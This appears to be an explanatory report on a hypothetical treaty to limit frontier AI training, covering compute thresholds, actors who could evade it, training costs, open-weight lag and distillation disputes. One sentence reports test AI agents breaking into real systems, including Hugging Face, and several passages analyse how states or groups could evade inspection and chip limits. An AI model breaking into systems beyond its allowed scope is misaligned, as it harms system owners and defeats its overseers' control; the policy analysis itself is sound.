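# States, companies and open-source groups outside an agreement to restrain AI

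## What would an agreement to restrain AI forbid, and who could be outside it?

An agreement to restrain AI would be a treaty whose parties promise to stop or limit the training of the most capable AI models. No such treaty exists, and as of early December 2026 no state has accepted a binding international ceiling on the size or ability of models built on its territory. The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have so far produced only a dialogue and a plan for a hotline. But researchers have drafted agreements in some detail, and the drafts make it possible to work out what members would give up and who could continue training such models outside the agreement.

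The members of such an agreement are the states that join it. An outsider is any state, company, group or person able to act free of its limits, either because the law does not reach them or because they ignore it. Outsiders matter because they can catch up while the members halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that a pause by the United States alone might give around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement elsewhere, would give perhaps a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up. Both figures are estimates of the time needed to match the most capable models of 2025, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how far those models were from being catastrophically dangerous.

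### How training works, and why proposals limit computing power

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, a program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, compares each prediction with the word fragment that actually followed, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of such corrections, the model can write, translate and program in a rough way. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on worked examples, or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. This stage usually takes much less computation. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference.

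Each correction consists of arithmetic, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that went into the model. People write these totals as powers of ten, so 10²⁴ FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. An H100, a chip that Nvidia designed for AI work, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, which is fairly normal in practice, a single chip would need about 32 years to do 10²⁴ operations, so developers use thousands of chips at once. To compare different kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same capacity. An H100 has roughly three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement, a shorter text from May 2026.

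Computation is easier to restrict than data or algorithms, which anyone who has them can copy. It requires chips, which are physical objects that an inspector can count. Chips are also expensive, a frontier training run needs thousands of them, and almost all of them pass through a few firms. Nvidia designs most, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC's machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. A second reason to limit computation is that developers know roughly how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the resulting model will be able to do.

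### The most detailed draft

Scher and colleagues work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. That belief explains how strict their draft is. They want a halt that could last decades, and where they do not know how much training is dangerous, they set the limit low.

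The draft, which they published in November 2025, has fifteen articles. Its core is a set of numerical thresholds:

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Smaller training runs | Above 10²² FLOP | Developer must report the run, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| Holding AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a monitored facility |

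The ban would forbid training runs of a size that is already common. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. The draft would let members keep using existing models but stop them from making better general ones. It would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

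Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and make a cluster about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's. Running at half speed, they would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week and the post-training limit in about ten weeks, but would need about two years to reach the main training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip limit therefore makes the main training limit slow to break, but someone with a legal, uninspected cluster could break the lower limits fairly quickly. The low limit on post-training matters because a published model already contains a large training run that somebody else paid for. Scher and colleagues count any new method that gets much more out of a little extra training among the major risks to their scheme.

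A Coalition Technical Body with inspectors would track chips from the factory onward and look for those already sold. A training run between the two main thresholds would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee this body and decide by unanimity. Other states could join the agreement but would not necessarily gain a seat on the council.

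The least familiar part of the draft is Article VIII, which restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and decentralized training, in which many separately owned computers train one model over the internet. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and the agreement would have to monitor clusters a hundredth of the size. Members would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here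 by arguing that a limit on chips alone would not stay effective.

The same trend has weakened the draft since its publication. If it held through 2025 and 2026, training a model as able as DeepSeek-R1 would now take roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the forbidden amount. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues claimed only that their plan would suffice "if implemented today", and that was a year ago. They also say the plan depends on there being no model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could do much of the work of AI research. That condition may be harder to restore. The draft controls training, but once such a model exists, members would have to control inference too, which calls for more intrusive inspection.

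### A looser design

Other proposals would let training continue under conditions. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. It would also set a threshold of computation, but a developer above the threshold could proceed, subject to audits of its models, information security and management, unless a network of national AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable and ordered a pause. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would forbid a large run until the world had solved a list of problems.

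The looser design asks less of members and would be easier to sign. Its success also depends less on what outsiders do. Members who keep training under audit keep improving their models, so outsiders have more catching up to do until the auditors call a pause, whereas if members stop training altogether, even a slow outsider eventually reaches their level.

### Who could be outside

Under international law, a treaty does not bind a holdout state, one that has declined to join or has left. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 convention that codifies the rules on treaties, provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any such obligation expressly in writing. A treaty rule can in time become customary law that binds everyone, but that takes wide and consistent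 practice, and a state that objects from the start can usually stay exempt. So a country that never joined could train a model of any size without breaking the agreement. The MIRI draft is consistent with this. Under Article I, signatories need only assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against work on superintelligence elsewhere. Members might use inducements and penalties on non-members, from offers of AI infrastructure to sanctions and, as a last resort, force, but they would have to justify these under law that also binds the non-member.

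A state that withdraws starts from a better position than one that never joined, because it may have learned from the members' facilities and kept its engineers. Article XV requires twelve months' notice, during which the other members may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. This works only if the state gives notice and cooperates, and a government that has decided to race to build superintelligence has a motive to say nothing, or to bar inspectors on the day it announces its departure.

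Companies are not parties to treaties. A treaty applies to them through the law of the country where they operate, and the MIRI draft obliges each signatory not to permit forbidden training within its jurisdiction. A company could therefore look for a permissive jurisdiction, meaning a country whose law allows the training or whose officials do not enforce the rules against it. That country might be a holdout, or a member whose government is too weak to enforce its ban.

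An open collective is harder to classify as inside or outside the agreement. It is a loose group that trains or improves models together and publishes the results, often with no single owner. Its contributors may live in twenty countries, only some of which have joined, so some contributors break the law while others do not. If each holds fewer than 16 H100-equivalents, none of them needs to put chips in a monitored building. MIRI includes decentralized training among its restricted fields of research to address this arrangement.

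That leaves wealthy individuals and fringe groups, most of whom would be outside the agreement because they defied it. They would usually live in a member state and have to hide their chips, electricity use and staff from its police. Their advantage is that they need nobody's permission and may not care about sanctions.

A member government that trains AI in secret differs from a holdout because it has promised to accept inspection, which other members can demand at short notice, whereas nobody has a treaty right to inspect a holdout. Scher and colleagues treat covert state projects as a threat comparable to countries outside the agreement, and much of the inspection system exists to catch them.

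### Where things stand in December 2026

Diplomacy sped up in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents being tested broke into real systems. In the best known, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They asked companies to test models before deployment and admit independent evaluators, and asked governments to agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN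 members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The statement is not binding, does not specify the thresholds and would not stop any training run. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

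Eight days later President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It recommends internal controls and puts the companies' own boards in charge of audits. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical account, stresses that the accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. The signatories called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and applies only to American companies.

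The United States and China held a first exchange on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit later that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official texts, compared in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), agree on almost everything except the name of the technology, which the US text calls "super intelligence", Mr Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text calls "AI". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought this modest result might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

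Mr Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. As Mr Bessent described it, the agreement covers the use of AI in war and does not limit what either side may train. During the trip, Mr Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

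France launched a "Paris Call" on 9 November with six states and ten AI companies, who promised some independent testing, early warnings and the ability to shut systems down. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, nobody has explained how the promises would be enforced. By the close of a UN summit in Barbados, 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states there to begin discussions, rather than negotiations, on a common framework for managing AI risk.

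Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to win agreement on a "Manchester" charter covering human control, transparency and independent evaluation. The plan is still a proposal and does not aim to halt AI development, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of a global dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. None of these texts or meetings has yet produced a proposed limit, in FLOP or chips, that states would promise not to exceed.

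## How much computing power, money and skill does a dangerous model take?

Any limit set in FLOP or chips would rest on a guess about how much training makes a model dangerous, which depends on the danger governments have in mind. They might worry about a model that gives strong help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, one that can do most of the work of AI research, or a superintelligence. By December 2026 OpenAI had given its best models the top danger rating for cyberattacks and a lower but still serious one for AI research. No developer claims to have built a superintelligence.

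*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defines dangerous models more broadly. Barnett, one of the researchers behind MIRI's draft agreement, calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause mass harm directly, if it can substantially help to build such a model, or if somebody could modify it to do either.

### Which models are already dangerous?

The best public evidence concerns cyberattacks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's computer network. The models had to take administrative control of the part of the network that held the research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers chose not to plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run,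 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026), so an attack of this type costs very little once such a model exists.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block such work in the public versions. The network had automated protection but no staff watching it, and a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI thought better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and a serious attacker would probably have all of these.

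OpenAI's own cyber ratings agree with the test. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework and a first for the company, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In November it gave both GPT-6.2 models the same cyber rating and put them one level lower, at "High", for biological and chemical weapons, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. In the 2025 version of the framework, a High biological rating meant a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. The biological and chemical rating is the company's own judgement, and AISI's test is not evidence for or against it.

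Developers also restrict who can use their most capable security models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI gives only approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its top model with fewer cyber and biology safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass its checks, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

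It is harder to say how close models are to automating AI research. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that it is the first model with that rating to be released outside the company. In the 2025 framework, High meant roughly that the model was as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That would speed researchers up a good deal but not replace them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, looked at the publicly available models in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and getting harder to measure. A government that waited for clear proof before acting might therefore get it late. The forecasters cited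 by Scher and colleagues give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for automating AI research.

Automated research would be especially hard to contain, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but, as Barnett points out, only a few to run. An outsider with a stolen or published copy would not have to repeat the training. But a few chips run only a few copies, and a research programme would need a great many copies working at once, plus more chips for the experiments they designed.

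Researchers know only that the amounts of training used so far have not produced a superintelligence, and they cannot say whether the next tenfold increase would. MIRI set its limit low because of this uncertainty, but a less worried government facing the same uncertainty could set it much higher.

### Time, chips and electricity

The training time of a model depends on four quantities:

**T = C / (N × p × u)**

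C is the total FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip and u is the share of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, and at about twice that in the less precise 8-bit format that MIRI assumes. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

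An outsider with 1,000 H100-equivalents running at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed could do 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 330 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 33 days, and one of 10²⁷ would take about 90 years.

Someone who wanted the model in 90 days would turn the formula round and solve for the number of chips:

| Size of run | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Cost of buying them | Electric power | Cost of renting instead |
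|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 370 | $11 million | 0.5 MW | $1–2 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,700 | $115 million | 5 MW | $12–24 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 370,000 | $11 billion | 500 MW | $1.2–2.4 billion |

The purchase costs use MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s and leave out buildings and most of the networking. The power figures are based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling. The rental costs use the range of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

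A medium-sized company could therefore carry out a 10²⁵ run. The run needs about as much electricity as 4,000 American homes, which a government could supply without attracting much outside notice. A 10²⁷ run needs about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a modern site would use less power than the table shows.

The share of peak speed that the chips reach is the least certain number in the calculation. Denain and Wu assume between 15% and 35% for pre-training on the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and between 5% and 20% for reinforcement learning. At 15%, the 330-day run would take more than two years. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as MIRI assumes, it would take under four months. On the assumptions behind the 330-day figure, a cluster at MIRI's 16-chip limit would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴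 FLOP, rather than two.

An outsider short of chips could also train a model for longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and it thinks runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. A nine-month run would need only about 1,200 chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider whose competitors have all agreed to stop would have less economic reason to keep its runs short.

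### What went into the 2026 models

No reliable public figure exists for the FLOP used to train the leading closed models of 2026, the ones their makers call dangerous. The most useful clue is a chip count from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. They were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 35% of peak, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI has not disclosed the run's length or efficiency, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

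A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be large but not extraordinary. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than that was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and on the trend at the time, about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027. These counts include some guesswork, because when a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training computation from models with similar test scores and known training totals. The method becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same scores with less computation.

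*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) refers to runs per month, each of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A site of that kind could do a 10²⁵ FLOP run in less than a day. If a member kept such a site for inference and then left the agreement, the formula would hardly matter to it, at least for runs of that size.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given ability each year, so any limit written in FLOP weakens over time. If that computation falls by a factor of r each year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run will match today's 10²⁵ FLOP run after log 10 / log r years. That is about 2.1 years if r is 3 and about 1.3 years if r is 6.

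Estimates of r range from 2× to 60× a year. The figure of about 3× behind MIRI's draft comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed halved every eight months, which is about 2.8× less each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, gives a range of 2× to 6×. Barnett's range is 3× to 60×, and its upper end comes from MIRI's work on catch-up progress, which estimates 16× to 60× a year. The tenfold gain would take ten months at 16× and less than seven at 60×.

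The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training up to 2023, so they missed most of the recent gains from post-training. MIRI's figures cover later years and include post-training. MIRI also compares each leading model with the cheapest later model that matched it. The later model's developer knows that the result is possible, can read about how others achieved it and can often train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation).

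Estimates also depend heavily on which models are compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, tried to measure directly how much better models had become for a fixed amount of training. The results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units of its capability scale a year, with a median of about 0.4. The paper warns that a careless version of this method could show an improvement of 5¹²× a year, or about 240 million times. That would happen if someone found a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart and assumed it would happen again every month.

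Much of the apparent progress in algorithms over time may come from larger training runs, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). It estimates that two changes could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they learned to train a model of a given size on more text. Both changes help large runs much more than small ones. If later improvements work the same way, an outsider with a small cluster will get less from them than the averages imply, and an agreement that capped the size of runs would also slow algorithmic progress.

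For an outsider trying to match an existing model, the catch-up rates seem more relevant, at least at first. But they come from a period when leading companies kept releasing stronger models that others could learn from. If members stopped, outsiders would eventually learn what they could from the existing models, and I would expect the rate to drop towards the lower estimates. Going beyond the frontier is slower still, because there is nobody to copy.

 

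One guess is that training GPT-6 Astra took 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computing power needed to match it falls by a factor of 3 each year, it would drop below 10²⁵ FLOP after almost four years, and a group with 1,000 H100-equivalents could then train such a model in under a year. At a factor of 6 the wait would be about two years and five months, and at 60 about one year.

Averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Members would have time to lower their thresholds if progress were steady, but a jump of that size could make a legal cluster dangerous before inspectors learned of the advance.

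### What money does not buy quickly

The final training run is only a small part of the cost of a new model. Developers first run many smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final runs for the models they released:

| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
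|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Given these shares, total spending is four to ten times the cost of the final runs. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, whose final run costs $12–24 million, might therefore take $50–250 million to develop. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai each spent about that much in a year, though they were working on several models. The shares are of money rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of money.

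An outsider could skip some of the experiments by copying methods that have already worked. If this saved a lot, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs than frontier companies do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

Staying at the frontier costs far more. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes in 2026. Few outsiders could match either figure, and most that could are governments.

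Data is a smaller obstacle for a group that only wants to copy existing models. Much of the text for pre-training is on the public internet. Good post-training data is scarcer because it consists of worked examples and tasks whose answers a computer can check, which developers spend part of their research budgets making.

Skilled people are harder to replace. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to progress at the frontier. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, but few have ever kept a training run going on thousands of chips. An inexperienced team would have more failed runs and would run its chips at a lower share of their peak speed, so training would take longer.

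But a single project does not need thousands of people. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors, and the papers on two other strong Chinese models list 177 (Qwen3) and 168 (Kimi K2). OpenAI credited 470 contributors for GPT-5. Author lists are a rough guide, since they can include people with small roles and omit those who built the data centre. Still, they suggest that about 200 capable people can produce a model near the frontier if they have the chips. A rich state could hire that many, though other governments would probably notice them leaving.

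The number of skilled people needed may also be falling. A model that works like a mid-career engineer can do some of the programming and testing that a small team would otherwise have to hire people to do, and outsiders can already pay to use such models. Barnett thinks that if AI systems could automate AI research, restrictions aimed at human researchers would become far less effective.

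## How much can outsiders take from models that already exist?

The costs given so far assume that an outsider trains a model from scratch, but few outsiders would need to. An outsider could download a model with published weights and build on it, train its own model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), or steal private weights. In each case another developer has already paid for the most expensive part. The outsider's gain therefore depends on how good the available models are and whether anyone is still improving them.

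### How far open-weight models trail

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model, modify it and pass it on. Most of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 come from China. In November the Chinese testing project SuperCLUE gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro the highest score among them, 61.5, followed by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash with 59.0 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with 50.7, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲*. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored highest overall, at 73.6. The French company Mistral has also published the weights of its Large 4 model, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

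Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no frontier model was significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This test is lenient toward open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher. The average gap was 8 points on the index, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

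Even six months may be too low an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed companies also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that faults at the companies hosting the open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests.

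A change to another index provides similar evidence. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that private questions or hidden answers carry 60% of the weight. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download, scored 32 against the leader's 58.

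AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the frontier on cyberattacks by four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, some within reach of a technical novice and some needing ten years' experience. On these, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In its 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months.

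AISI cautioned that this result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump it saw in closed models' cyber skills in April 2026. Later tests suggest that open models have not kept up as well. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it significantly below the latest closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it could not complete the hardest stages of turning browser flaws into working attacks. On 16 October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best open model.

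### What further training adds

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly six times the limit that MIRI's draft would set on training runs. An outsider can download the model and do its own post-training.

DeepSeek's own models give some idea of how much further training adds. On Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 133 on the index. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which the company made by training V3 further, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and scored 142. About a fifth more computation raised the score by 9 points, slightly more than the average gap between open and closed models a year later. The extra 7 × 10²³ FLOP is the difference between two estimates and leaves out failed experiments. DeepSeek also knew its own model well, so an outsider working from the published weights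 might gain less.

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind R1, is slow on a small cluster. Denain and Wu assume it runs at 5% to 20% of peak speed. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would need between 40 days and five months to do 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and a cluster at MIRI's 16-chip limit would need at least seven years. An outsider with a thousand unmonitored chips could therefore repeat a gain like DeepSeek's within months, but a small laboratory that obeyed the chip limit could not.

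### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. DeepSeek, for example, trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results, which depended heavily on the size of the student model. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On a test of competition mathematics, even the smallest student scored 83.9%, against R1's 97.3%. So an outsider who wants one narrow skill can save far more than one who wants a generally capable model.

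Epoch AI estimates that the saving for a broadly capable model is several-fold but probably less than tenfold, though it acknowledges that the evidence is patchy. The amount of data needed is not a great obstacle, since about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1. But a student model cannot learn skills from a model that its owner keeps private, and developers probably still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

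American developers say that Chinese companies have used distillation on a huge scale without permission. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of this by DeepSeek. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By the autumn it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, and the numbers had grown. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals:

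| Company accused | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation", according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Three weeks later OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and tied the campaign's core to people linked to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* also covers an anonymously sourced report that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers to train their latest models. Nobody has published server logs or training data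 supporting that claim.

The accused companies have said less. DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its R1 paper for *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its web data would have included some text written by AI. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the accusation against it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime is one of the seven companies on Anthropic's later list. The Chinese government called the American claims unfounded and described distillation as common practice.

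American companies have borrowed from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The companies that accuse rivals of distillation also have a commercial interest in restricting them. Their evidence supports the claim that somebody collected a great many answers from their models, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

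### Stolen weights

A thief who obtained a frontier model's weights would have no lag on the day of the theft. The weights could fit on a portable drive, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte.

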